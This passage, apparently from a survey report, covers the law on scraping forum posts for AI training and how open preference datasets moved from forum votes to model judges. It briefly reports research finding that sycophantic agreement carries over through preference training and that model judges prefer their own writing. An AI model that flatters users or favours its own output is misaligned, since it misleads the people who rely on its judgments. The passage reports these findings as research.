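| Reddit | May 2024 | Public Content Policy | Commercial collecting and training without a contract; some analysis of users, such as background checks |
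| Reddit | Mid-2024 | New robots.txt | Collecting by crawlers without an agreement |
| Reddit | November 2025 | Responsible Builder Policy | Collecting without approval; training without written permission; keeping copies after a project, and so republishing them; analysing sensitive traits |
| Reddit | November 2026 to March 2027 | End of RSS and the public API | Collecting outside Reddit's platform without an agreement |
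| Stack Exchange | March to June 2023 | Pause of the data dump | Collecting in bulk, temporarily |
| Stack Exchange | July 2024 | Login and download condition | Training language models; republishing for that purpose |
| X | June 2025 | New developer agreement | Training foundation or frontier models |

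## Do the restrictions legally bind people who build open datasets?

In the United States, a site's terms can probably bind a researcher who opened an account or registered for the API, because that person agreed to a contract. The terms are much less likely to bind someone who downloads a finished dataset from another website. American courts disagree about whether federal copyright law overrides a contract that forbids copying other people's posts. In the European Union, a university may collect posts for research even if the terms forbid it, but it has less freedom to publish them.

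### Copyright and contract

Copyright lets an author control anyone's copying of a text. In the US, a person accused of infringement can argue that the copying was fair use, an exception that depends on the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the person copied and the effect on the work's market. AI developers have had some success with this defence. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) reports that Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic's training on copyrighted books was fair use, although the authors' claims over pirated copies went forward.

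A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, but it can forbid things that copyright law allows. Suppose a doctoral student registers for Reddit's API, agrees not to train models on the data, and then trains a small reward model on 10,000 comments. A court could find the training to be fair use and still hold that the student broke the agreement. Reddit would have to prove that the student accepted the terms and that the breach caused it a loss. For a non-commercial project that loss might be small, so the student is more likely to lose the account than to pay damages.

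A site's terms may not bind a visitor who never agreed to them. US courts usually enforce terms that a user clicked to accept, but are much more reluctant to enforce terms behind a link that nobody had to open. The wording matters too. In January 2024 a federal judge ruled that Meta's terms did not stop Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data, from collecting public Facebook and Instagram pages while logged out. In November 2022 another court held that hiQ, a company that scraped LinkedIn members' profiles, had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, even though an appeals court had earlier found that scraping public pages probably didn't break the federal anti-hacking law. Reddit's move towards logins therefore strengthens its legal position as well as making its pages harder to scrape.

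### Who owns a forum post

The person who wrote a post owns it. Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) points out that Reddit's terms leave users "any ownership rights" they have in their content. The terms give Reddit a non-exclusive licence to use that content, but US law allows only the holder of an exclusive right to sue for infringement, so Reddit can't bring an ordinary copyright claim over a user's comment. The user can, but an American author must first register the work with the Copyright Office, which hardly anyone does for a Reddit comment.

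Copyright does not protect facts, such as a comment's score or the label in a preference pair. In SHP, it covers the text of the comments but not the information about which one people preferred. A builder could therefore publish the labels and links to the comments with little copyright difficulty, though other teams would then have to retrieve the text themselves. EU law gives database makers a separate right, but only if they are based in the EU, and Reddit and Stack Exchange are American companies.

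The site itself can enforce its contracts, protect its servers and, in some circumstances, sue people who break through its technical barriers. Reddit has tried all three across two lawsuits.

### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in a San Francisco state court on 4 June 2025. It alleged that Anthropic's bots kept visiting the site after Reddit had asked it to stop, and that the company trained its Claude models on users' personal data without their consent. Anthropic disagreed and promised to defend itself "vigorously" (Fortune (2025) reported both positions). Reddit made five claims under California law:

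- Breach of contract: Anthropic broke the user agreement's ban on scraping for commercial use.
- Unjust enrichment: Anthropic profited from content that it obtained by getting around Reddit's safeguards.
- Trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's movable property: the bots burdened Reddit's servers.
- Tortious interference with contract: Anthropic disrupted Reddit's agreements with its own users, which include promises about privacy.
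- Unfair competition: Anthropic, among other things, publicly claimed to honour robots.txt while ignoring it on Reddit.

None of these is a copyright claim, but Anthropic argued that they were copyright claims under other names. In July 2025 it moved the case to federal court, where copyright disputes belong. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* quotes Vivek Jayaram, an intellectual property lawyer, who thought Reddit was avoiding a pure copyright fight "because those claims are harder to prove".

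Judge Trina Thompson sent the case back to the state court on 30 March 2026. She applied a two-part test from section 301 of the Copyright Act, which preempts (displaces) a state-law claim if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the claimed right is equivalent to one that copyright gives. Reddit's content met the first part. The second part depends on whether the claim requires proof of an extra element that makes it different in kind from a complaint about copying.

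According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), Thompson found such an element in all five claims. The user agreement restricts how visitors may reach the site and forbids conduct that harms its infrastructure, neither of which copyright regulates. The unjust enrichment and trespass claims rest on getting past technical safeguards. The interference claim concerns users' privacy, and the unfair competition claim includes the alleged false statements about robots.txt. The order, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026), described Reddit's complaint as concerning restrictions on "the method and purpose of access".

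This was a ruling on where to hear the case. A defendant who moves a case to federal court has to show that it belongs there, and the court sends it back if there is any doubt. Thompson worked from Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer. Parts of her order still read like a verdict, including a statement that the user agreement binds Anthropic. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer had described the supposed contract as "an allegation of a bargain" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026), reads the order as a sign that user agreements can create liability on their own, but leaves open whether the claims will succeed.

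Anthropic has since repeated the preemption argument in the state court through a demurrer, which asks the court to dismiss claims that would fail even if the alleged facts were true. Judge Harold Kahn heard nearly two hours of argument on 12 August 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). Miller (2026) reports in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* that he seemed receptive to Reddit's point about privacy but did not indicate how he would rule. As of early December 2026, no later step in the case had been reported.

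Much of Reddit's complaint wouldn't apply to an academic dataset builder. A university team that collects threads slowly through an approved account has not burdened the servers, lied about robots.txt or sold a product. It could still face the contract claim if it then trained a model on the threads without permission.

### Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity

Reddit's other lawsuit, filed in October 2025, relies on a federal law against breaking digital locks. Reddit sued SerpApi, which sells a tool that fetches Google's search results for other companies' programs, two other scraping companies, and Perplexity, which runs an AI service that answers questions from web pages. Reddit alleges that they took its posts from Google's results pages. According to the complaint, the three scraping companies opened almost three billion results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025.

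Google protects those pages with SearchGuard, which uses CAPTCHAs and other tests to block programs while letting people through. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing a measure that controls access to copyrighted works, and separately forbids supplying tools for doing so. It lets "any person injured" sue, so Reddit can sue under it without owning the posts, although Reddit does own tens of thousands that it wrote itself.

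Judge Paul Engelmayer (MLex, *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI*, 2026) let most of the case proceed on 31 July 2026. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), Reddit may pursue both companies for circumventing SearchGuard and for conspiracy, and SerpApi for supplying the tool. Engelmayer dismissed a claim under a separate DMCA provision on tools that defeat limits on copying, because SearchGuard controls who gets in, not what they do afterwards. He also dismissed the unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims, ruling that copyright law preempts them.

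The defendants argued that SearchGuard doesn't control access to pages that any person can read. Engelmayer compared SearchGuard to a front door with facial recognition that opens only for residents. He was deciding whether Reddit's allegations, if true, would amount to a violation, so Reddit still has to prove them.

Eleven days earlier, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California had dismissed Google's own lawsuit against SerpApi over the same system. SerpApi (2026) called the dismissal a win for everyone who depends on an open internet. PPC Land reports that Gonzalez Rogers barred Google from refiling over results without copyrighted material, but let it try again over results that show such material in an information panel. Engelmayer thought Reddit's case was different because Reddit had described specific terms in its contract with Google that required protection against unauthorised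 access.

Under the DMCA, dataset builders take a much greater legal risk by bypassing a CAPTCHA than by ignoring robots.txt. In December 2025, in the publisher Ziff Davis's case against OpenAI, Judge Sidney Stein ruled that crawling a site against its robots.txt instructions is not circumvention (Sookman, 2025). A CAPTCHA blocks crawlers, whereas robots.txt only contains a request to stay out. Fair use may not protect a researcher who bypasses a CAPTCHA, because courts disagree about whether circumvention is unlawful when it leads to no infringement, and Engelmayer did not resolve that disagreement.

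### The argument that copyright overrides the terms

Alsup made the fullest case against Reddit's position in May 2024, a year before the ruling on books. X Corp., the company behind X, had sued Bright Data for scraping and selling public posts in breach of its terms, and Alsup dismissed the claims. Like Reddit, X had only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts. He reasoned that enforcing its ban on scraping would let X exclude others as if it owned the posts, block copying that fair use permits, and give X control over facts that copyright leaves free to all. He dismissed X's claims about access to its servers because it had not shown any harm to them, but later let it pursue a narrower version based on server strain.

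The federal appeals court in New York had reached a similar result in 2022. Genius, a site where users transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. The court held that copyright law preempted the contract claim. Other appeals courts have taken the opposite view since 1996. That year, in a case about a telephone directory on CD-ROM, the Seventh Circuit reasoned that a contract differs from copyright because it affects only its parties.

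Mike Masnick of Techdirt objects to Reddit's suit against SerpApi and Perplexity, arguing that a licence to display users' posts gives Reddit no right to enforce their copyrights. He also argues that a win for Reddit would endanger search engines and archives, which also depend on programs that read public pages. SerpApi's founder, Julien Khaleghy, stresses in a statement distributed by PR Newswire (2026) that Reddit's contributors "posted publicly, freely, and in good faith". SerpApi sells scraping services, but the point about ownership holds regardless. Masnick's warning about archives has partly come true, since Reddit now limits the Internet Archive's crawler.

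The rulings conflict on unjust enrichment. Thompson thought that bypassing Reddit's safeguards made the claim different from a copyright claim, while Engelmayer thought that circumvention did not make it different. Both are trial judges, so neither binds the other or Judge Kahn. Still, complaints about how somebody obtained the data, such as by overloading servers or bypassing technical protections, have generally done better than complaints about the copying itself. A ban on training doesn't fit neatly into either group. It limits what people do with data they already have, so it looks like an ordinary contract term, but training also requires copying, which copyright law governs. Alsup's reasoning seems to fit better for a researcher who copies public comments without harming the site, though a cautious university lawyer would not rely on it.

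### Can Stack Exchange add a no-training condition?

CC BY-SA, the Creative Commons licence on Stack Exchange posts, lets anyone copy and adapt them for any purpose, including commercial ones, if they credit the author and release any adapted version under the same licence. It makes no exception for AI training. It forbids people who pass the material on from adding terms that restrict what recipients may do with it.

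A no-training condition restricts recipients, so Stack Exchange can't make it part of the licence. The company could claim that it distributes the dump under the separate, broader licence that contributors grant it through its terms of service. It could also say that the tick box is a condition for using its download service and doesn't affect anyone's rights in the posts. The software company Red Hat has used a similar arrangement since 2023. Its customers may lawfully share the source code they receive, but Red Hat may end their subscriptions if they do.

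The second reply is more convincing, because the penalty Stack Exchange threatens is refusing future downloads. Stack Exchange may also be able to enforce the promise made by the person who ticked the box, though that person could raise the same preemption argument that Anthropic is making against Reddit. But the condition does not bind people who later receive the file, because CC BY-SA gives each new recipient permission directly from the contributors, whatever the previous holder agreed to. If Stack Exchange is breaking the licence by adding the condition, it is the contributors who would have to sue.

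### What European law allows

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and correlations. Analyzing votes to find preferences fits this definition well.

Article 3 lets universities, other research organisations and institutions such as libraries copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. They may keep the copies, stored securely, to check their results. Article 7 makes any contract term that contradicts this exception unenforceable. A Dutch university can therefore mine threads that anyone can read on the web, even if Reddit's terms forbid it. But the exception does not oblige Reddit to open its API or issue an account, and it lets rights holders protect the security of their networks. As Reddit puts more of its site behind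 a login, lawful access becomes harder to establish.

Article 4 applies to anyone, including companies and hobbyists, for any purpose. But rights holders can opt out, using machine-readable means for web content, and Article 7 does not stop contracts from overriding Article 4. On a forum, the rights holders are the users, so one could question whether a site's robots.txt file opts out on their behalf, which is a legal form of Lawenda's "delegated consent" problem.

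The leading case concerns LAION, a German non-profit that published a dataset of almost six billion image links with captions. To build it, LAION downloaded the images and used software to check that each matched its caption. Robert Kneschke sued over one image, a preview of his photograph from a stock agency whose terms banned automated programs. In September 2024 a Hamburg court held that Germany's version of Article 3 permitted the download, because creating a dataset can count as scientific research even if companies later use it. An appeals court upheld the result in December 2025. It found that Article 4 applied too, since software in 2021 could not reliably read a ban written in ordinary language. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's highest civil court.

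Kneschke v. LAION is encouraging for people who build datasets, but LAION published links to the photographs, not the photographs themselves. Articles 3 and 4 permit copying but not making the copies available to the public. Germany allows a research team to share copies with a defined group for joint research and with individual outsiders who are checking the work. A public download page goes well beyond that. Data protection law applies separately, because a pseudonymous comment can still identify its author.

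Releasing a trained model raises a different problem, because the model may contain some of the text. In November 2025, a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were copies and that the mining exceptions did not cover them. The same month, the High Court in London held that, under British law, an image model that stores no images is not itself an infringing copy. A reward model should be safer to release than a chatbot because it returns a score, so users can't easily extract the comments it learned from, but no court has yet tested that distinction.

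### Three cases

SHP was published before Reddit changed its API terms. Its dataset card relies on the terms in force at the time, under which users own their comments and Reddit grants a revocable licence to copy and display them. Reddit's later terms don't automatically apply to work that the Stanford team had already finished, and people who download SHP from Hugging Face have made no agreement with Reddit about it. However, the old licence was revocable, and commenters keep their copyright, so they could ask for their comments to be removed. In practice, whether a dataset contains the text itself has mattered more than its legal status. SHP does and still works, while ELI5 relied on a script that fetched the posts from Pushshift, and Hugging Face now lists it as defunct because that source is unavailable.

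A university that starts a new scrape of Reddit is in a weaker legal position in the US than in Europe. An American team with an account has accepted Reddit's terms, and its defence depends on fair use covering the copying and a court finding the contract claim preempted. Bypassing a CAPTCHA may also violate the DMCA. A European team can collect and analyse public threads under Article 3, but it would be safer publishing the comments' addresses and labels than the comments themselves. If Reddit sued in the US, it is unclear whether the court would apply Article 7.

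The third builder wants to use a Stack Exchange dump that a volunteer downloaded and uploaded elsewhere. The volunteer, who ticked the box, may lose access to future dumps. The builder never ticked it, has the authors' permission under CC BY-SA, and may train a reward model on the votes. This is the safest of the three positions if the builder credits the authors and publishes any adapted dataset under the same licence. With the June 2025 dump, the builder should also remove the fabricated entries, because no contributor wrote or licensed them.

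## What has replaced forum votes in open datasets?

Language models now write nearly all the answers in open preference datasets and make most of the judgments. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe 40 million pairs they gathered from more than 40 public sources for the AI company Skywork. Over 99% of the pairs contained prompts or answers that a model had written, and at most about a million originally had labels from people. The team left out datasets whose licences forbid reuse, so its pool may overstate the change. Most of the 4.8 million forum pairs in SHP-2 can't be in the pool, because they would make up 12% of it and less than 1% of its pairs have no model-written text.

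Researchers call this material synthetic preference data: a model supplies the judgment, and usually the answers too.

### How models produce a preference pair

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that many later projects follow. It started with 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. About 20,000 came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Others were questions that test whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

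For each prompt, four models chosen at random from a pool of 17 each wrote an answer. The pool ranged from GPT-4 down to Alpaca 7B, a small early chatbot. It included several sizes of the same model families so that similar writing styles would appear in both good and bad answers, and a reward model could not rely on style to tell them apart.

GPT-4 then judged the four answers together. It scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of what each score meant, and it had to give reasons. The last step turns the scores into pairs. If the four averages are 4.5, 4, 3 and 2, a builder can pair every answer with every other, which gives six pairs, or keep only the 4.5 and the 2, whose order the judge is least likely to have wrong. UltraFeedback yields 340,025 pairs, a little over five per prompt rather than six, presumably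 because ties produce no pair.

This procedure avoids two faults of forum votes. No answer benefits from being posted earlier, and the judge can't see other ratings, so there is no herding. But GPT-4 was both the judge and one of the 17 models that wrote answers, so it sometimes scored its own work.

Forum votes did not disappear at once. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on UltraFeedback, which uses GPT-4's scores, together with Reddit votes from SHP and two sets of human comparisons. They trained another on UltraFeedback alone. On WebGPT, a set of human comparisons that neither model had trained on, the two were about equally accurate, at 65.2% and 65.1%. On SHP's own test pairs, the model trained with Reddit votes was 73.7% accurate and the other 68.4%. Reward models seem to learn general judgment well enough from GPT-4's scores that adding human choices makes little difference,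 but they learn the taste of Reddit's users less well.

### What open projects use now

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) kept much of this recipe for Tülu 3, which it released with its training data in November 2024. Tülu 3's judge was GPT-4o, according to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025).

The Tülu 3 dataset did best in a comparison from November 2025. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained the same models on five popular open datasets, with identical settings, and ran each model on 14 tests. None of the five datasets takes its labels from forum votes. Tülu 3 raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 50.1 to 54.0. UltraFeedback raised it to 51.4, and HelpSteer, whose ratings come from people, only to 50.4. HelpSteer is small, and the tests mostly measure knowledge, mathematics and coding rather than whether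 people like the answers, so these results don't show that model judges are better than human ones.

Ai2 built the preference data for Olmo 3 Think, a model that reasons at length before it answers, without using a judge. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the preferred answers come from Qwen3 32B, an open-weight Alibaba model (anyone can download its parameters), and the rejected answers come from a deliberately weaker model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) identifies the weaker model as Qwen3 0.6B, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters.

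Ai2's developers call the method delta learning. Training Olmo on more of Qwen3 32B's answers had made it worse, which suggested that it had learned about as much as it could by imitation. Pairing the same answers with bad ones let it learn from the difference between them. Direct preference optimisation on these pairs raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo's score from 75.8 to 81.9 on a coding test and from 69.1 to 78.6 on the chat test AlpacaEval 2, but lowered its score for following precise instructions from 83.9 to 80.6.

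*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* tested whether using a judge works better than always preferring the larger model's answer. The researchers labelled pairs of answers from Qwen models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters both ways, with GPT-4o as the judge. The two sets of labels trained about equally good models, except on AlpacaEval 2. Preferring the larger model's answer doesn't always help much, however. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), training on answers from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B raised a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model's average over four tests by only 0.67 points.

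The Olmo developers say openly that they use this stage of training to raise capability, whereas earlier work treated it as a way to bring models closer to human values. The labels in their dataset record which model was larger, so the dataset is preference data in form only. Training on these pairs can still give a model habits that nobody chose. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that sycophantic agreement, the tendency to tell users that they are right, carries over to the trained model even when the training data is unrelated to sycophancy.

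Skywork put people back into the process, but fewer than 20 of them. These annotators labelled pairs over roughly nine months, using search engines and chatbots to check facts. A group of models then labelled similar pairs, using the human-labelled pairs as examples. Reward models trained on these labels sorted the remaining tens of millions of pairs, and the first group of models resolved cases where a reward model disagreed with the existing label. At the reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, the annotators would have produced about 80,000 to 120,000 labels in nine months, equal to less than half a percent of the 26 million pairs that Skywork kept.

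*TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a preference dataset made with almost no human work. GPT-4 wrote 27,715 prompts in Chinese, guided by China's official list of university subjects. For each prompt, 65 models wrote answers, a program picked five dissimilar ones, and GPT-4 compared them.

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open Japanese models trained on their own answers. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored most of them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The team kept the best and worst answers as a pair only if the best scored above 6 and led by at least 2 points. It also dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep the model from learning to equate length with quality. This left 154,561 pairs for the smaller of the two models.

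| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the answers | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (2023), for comparison | Reddit users | Reddit users | Reddit voters |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | People and models, through six public datasets | 17 models | GPT-4 |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | People and models | A pool of models | GPT-4o |
| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | People and models, including users of ChatGPT | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | Nobody: the larger model wins |
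| Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) | Mostly models and chatbot users, through more than 40 public sources | Almost entirely models | Fewer than 20 people, then a group of models |
| TaP (2025) | GPT-4 | 65 models | GPT-4 |
| LLM-jp-4 (2026) | People and models | The model in training | gpt-oss-120b |

People still write many of the prompts. More than 40,000 of the prompts for Olmo 3 Think come from WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. Like forum posters, these users had genuine questions, but nobody asked them which answer they liked.

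### Whose preferences does a model judge express?

Some of a model judge's preferences come from the people who trained it. OpenAI tuned GPT-4 on comparisons made by hired annotators who followed the company's guidelines, and it has not released those comparisons. Anyone who trains on GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback indirectly adopts those annotators' judgments and cannot find out who the annotators were or where they disagreed.

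The judge's written instructions add the dataset builder's view of what makes a good answer. In TaP, the judge scores relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness. LLM-jp's helpfulness instructions also reward depth, creativity and specificity. None of TaP's criteria would reward the story about Einstein's referee that won on Stack Exchange's site for academics, and a judge might mark it down for not answering the question.

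Cui and colleagues have some evidence that the instructions matter. When they replaced GPT-4's four separate scores with a single overall score, their reward model's accuracy on WebGPT fell from 65.2% to 62.0%. But GPT-4 saw the answers one at a time when it gave the overall scores and four at a time when it gave the separate ones, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

The text used to train a judge also affects which answers it rates highly. Ai2's developers evidently thought that text from other companies' models could carry unwanted values. When they prepared example answers for an earlier stage of Olmo 3's training, they removed those whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values, though most effects of this kind are harder to spot.

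In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) measured language-model judges' preference for machine-written text. They had language models summarise 100 news articles that each already had a human-written summary. Each test set compared four model summaries with the human one. Two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, judged every pair of summaries once in each order. For each pair, the researchers split one point between the two summaries according to how likely the judge was to choose each.

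The models' average was higher than the human summaries' average by 0.558 with the smaller judge and 0.620 with the larger. If a judge always chose the model summary over the human one, the human average would be 0 and the models' average would be only 0.625, because the model summaries also compete with one another. The larger judge therefore almost never chose a human summary.

Poor human summaries could explain part of this. The ones in this collection are short highlights that news sites published with their articles, and human readers might also prefer a model's fuller version. A second test gives some reason to think that quality isn't the whole explanation. The researchers trained the judges further on about 15,000 human-written answers to general questions, then tested them on the same summaries. The smaller judge's preference for machine text vanished, at −0.013, while the larger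 one's fell only to 0.498. However, the smaller judge now chose every source about half the time, so it may have lost the ability to tell good summaries from bad ones rather than its bias.

A model judge's bias against human writing can't change the labels in a dataset where models wrote all the answers. It would matter if someone used a model judge to relabel old forum pairs alongside machine-written ones, because the forum answers would tend to lose. A judge's preference for its own writing is a more immediate problem for synthetic data. Schaffelder and Gatt found that both Llama judges preferred their own summaries to those from other sources by about a quarter of a point, and GPT-4 could have done the same in UltraFeedback.

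### How well do model judges match people?

The most obvious argument for model judges is speed. At the pace of Skywork's annotators, labelling the 340,025 pairs in UltraFeedback would take two to just over three years. Skywork puts the cost of a human label at $0.10 to $0.70, so the same job would cost about $34,000 to $238,000. A model judge also applies the same written standard from the first pair to the last, without fatigue.

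The TaP study also suggests that model judges' choices are close to average human judgment. Jin and colleagues asked three PhD students, all native Chinese speakers working in computer science, to choose the better of two answers to each of 300 prompts, or to call a tie. Any two students agreed on 77% to 80% of the items. Six model judges, including GPT-4, DeepSeek V2.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with one another on 90% to 96%, averaging 93%. Agreement between a student and a model ranged from 74% to 90% and averaged 83%, slightly higher than agreement between students.

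This can happen if people share a general view of what is better but often depart from it on particular items. Suppose each student independently departs from the majority view 12% of the time. Two students agree when both follow it or both depart from it, which happens with probability

$$0.88^2 + 0.12^2 \approx 0.79$$

This is close to the observed 78%. A judge that always gave the majority view would agree with each student 88% of the time, more often than the students agree with each other. The models also had an advantage in consistency, because the researchers averaged each model's scores across both orders of every pair, while the students judged each pair once.

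The models also seem to depart from human judgment on the same items. By the same arithmetic, a model that agrees with such a student 83% of the time has to follow the majority view on about 93% of the items. Two models that departed from that view independently would agree with each other about 88% of the time, but the six models averaged 93%. The calculation is rough, since it ignores ties and treats the three students as alike, and 300 items is a small sample. But it suggests that asking six models gives a builder much less than six independent opinions.

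Liu and colleagues at Skywork found less favourable results for model judges when they compared several labelling methods against their best human labels. On questions with a fairly objective answer, models working alone matched 75% of the labels and people without tools matched 81%. On subjective questions, the figures were 63% and 76%. Models that could consult similar examples labelled by people did best, matching 93% of the labels on the more objective questions and 84% on the subjective ones.

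These figures are lower than those in TaP partly because the tasks differ. The TaP answers come from 65 models of very different ability and were selected in a way that made them dissimilar, so the better one is often obvious. Skywork used pairs without this selection and compared the labels with reference labels from people who could use search engines and chatbots. This comparison favours methods similar to the one that produced the reference labels, which may be one reason people without tools didn't do better.

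Skywork also measured whether the labels improved a reward model. Filtering the training pairs with model judges alone raised its average score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. With written guidance for each pair, they raised it by 1.1, and with search engines and chatbots as well, by 3.2. Most of the benefit of human labeling therefore came from giving people the means to check an answer, which forum voters and unaided annotators usually lack.

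Errors are common in the finished datasets too. Djuhera and colleagues scored the pairs in five datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, including Tülu 3 and UltraFeedback, the preferred answer got the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The rate was higher in the fifth, a dataset of computer code, perhaps because errors in code are easier to recognise than weak prose. Some of the mismatches must be the reward model's mistakes, since it was also trained on open preference datasets. But when the researchers combined the five datasets and removed doubtful or redundant pairs, the resulting dataset was 30% smaller than Tülu 3's and produced better models.

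Shared tastes matter more if developers repeatedly train models on selected answers from earlier ones. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, analysed this loop mathematically. In each round, a model writes many candidate answers, a reward selects one, with higher-scoring answers more likely to win, and the next model trains on the selected answers. Suppose that one of two rewards, $r_1$ or $r_2$, makes each selection, with probabilities $q$ and $1-q$. If the current model gives answer $x$ with probability $p_{\text{old}}(x)$ and there are many candidates, the next model gives it with probability

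$$p_{\text{new}}(x) = p_{\text{old}}(x)\,\big[q\,A(x) + (1-q)\,B(x)\big]$$

where $A(x)$ is $e^{r_1(x)}$ divided by its average over the current model's answers, and $B(x)$ is the same ratio for $r_2$. If only one reward makes the selections, the bracket is greater than 1 for answers that score well and less than 1 for the rest, so the model gradually narrows to the top-scoring answers. If two rewards favour clearly different answers, both kinds survive, in proportions close to $q$ and $1-q$.

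The guarantee is weaker for small groups. Suppose a minority's reward makes 10% of the selections and also scores the majority's favourite answers fairly well. It will then often select those answers, and the proof no longer rules out the loss of the minority's favourites. The theory is idealised, because it assumes that each model learns the selected answers perfectly and that no fresh human text enters. Even so, a builder who wants to preserve different tastes needs judges that differ, and the six judges in TaP mostly agreed.

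### What AI companies allow others to do with their models' output

Builders who use models instead of forum votes have to deal with the AI companies' terms rather than the forums'. Liu and colleagues of the LLM-jp project summarise the main ones. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to develop competing models. Anthropic's commercial terms restrict customers from building competing products or training competing models without its approval. Meta's licences for Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 let people train other models on the output, but they set rules for naming a released model and add conditions for products with very many users.

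As with Stack Exchange's tick box, OpenAI's terms can bind Cui and colleagues, who used its service to have GPT-4 score the answers, but probably not a student who downloads UltraFeedback from Hugging Face. It is also unclear whether a university's small reward model competes with ChatGPT. UltraFeedback is still widely used, and Djuhera and colleagues published an annotated copy in 2025.

The LLM-jp team decided not to rely on such arguments. It wants anyone, including companies that might compete with OpenAI, to be able to use, change and redistribute its models. It therefore builds training data only with models under open-source licences that suit this aim, which excludes Claude, Llama and the GPT models available only through OpenAI's service. It also rejects other people's datasets if it finds that the builders used an excluded model, even if they released the data under a permissive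 licence.

This rule excludes UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 preference data because of the models that judged them, and Skywork's collection because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the models that labelled it. It allows Stack Exchange posts, which are in LLM-jp-4's training text, so the forum's licence is less of an obstacle for this team than the terms on GPT-4's output.

Following the rule can take computing power that few university groups have. The team wanted to use FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, but a Llama model had graded the sample of pages used to train its filter. The team therefore regraded the same 450,000 pages with Qwen3 32B, trained a new filter on the results and ran it over 24.5 billion documents, which took 128 high-end processors about a day and a half.

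Open-weight judges remove most of this difficulty for preference data. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under the Apache 2.0 licence, which places no restriction on training competing models, and Alibaba used the same licence for Qwen3 32B. A team can run either model on its own machines and publish the exact version and instructions so others can check its labels. Nobody can check UltraFeedback's labels this way once OpenAI withdraws the version of GPT-4 that judged its responses.

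A permissive licence doesn't make the judge model's preferences more local, though. LLM-jp aims to give Japan models that don't depend on foreign developers, yet OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote most of the example answers that LLM-jp-4 was first trained to imitate. The team then had gpt-oss-120b score those answers and kept only the ones with full marks for accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality. gpt-oss-120b also chose between the answers that the trained model later wrote itself.

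## What feedback do AI companies hold that outsiders cannot use?

The models that judge answers for open datasets learned many of their preferences from human feedback that their developers keep private. AI companies pay annotators to compare answers, collect ratings and other signals from their chatbot users, and license posts and votes from forums. Lab-internal preference data is what they gather from annotators and users but don't release. The companies have published few figures about it since 2023.

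### Hired annotators

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveys what five companies had published up to August 2025 about six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Its questions included who the annotators were, how the companies chose them and how many comparisons the annotators made. Most of the answers come from documents from 2022 and 2023.

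OpenAI gave the most detail, in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers without ties produces 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors ranked answers to about 51,000 prompts, and OpenAI's customers had written about 41,000 of those. OpenAI chose the contractors partly because their rankings and their judgments of sensitive content matched those of its researchers. The researchers acknowledged that the model reflected the preferences of a specific group, themselves included, and not human values in general.

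Anthropic was less strict in the same year and did not drop workers for disagreeing with one another. Its workers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. To collect data on harm, the company asked them to provoke the model and mark the more harmful reply. This work produced about 160,000 comparisons.

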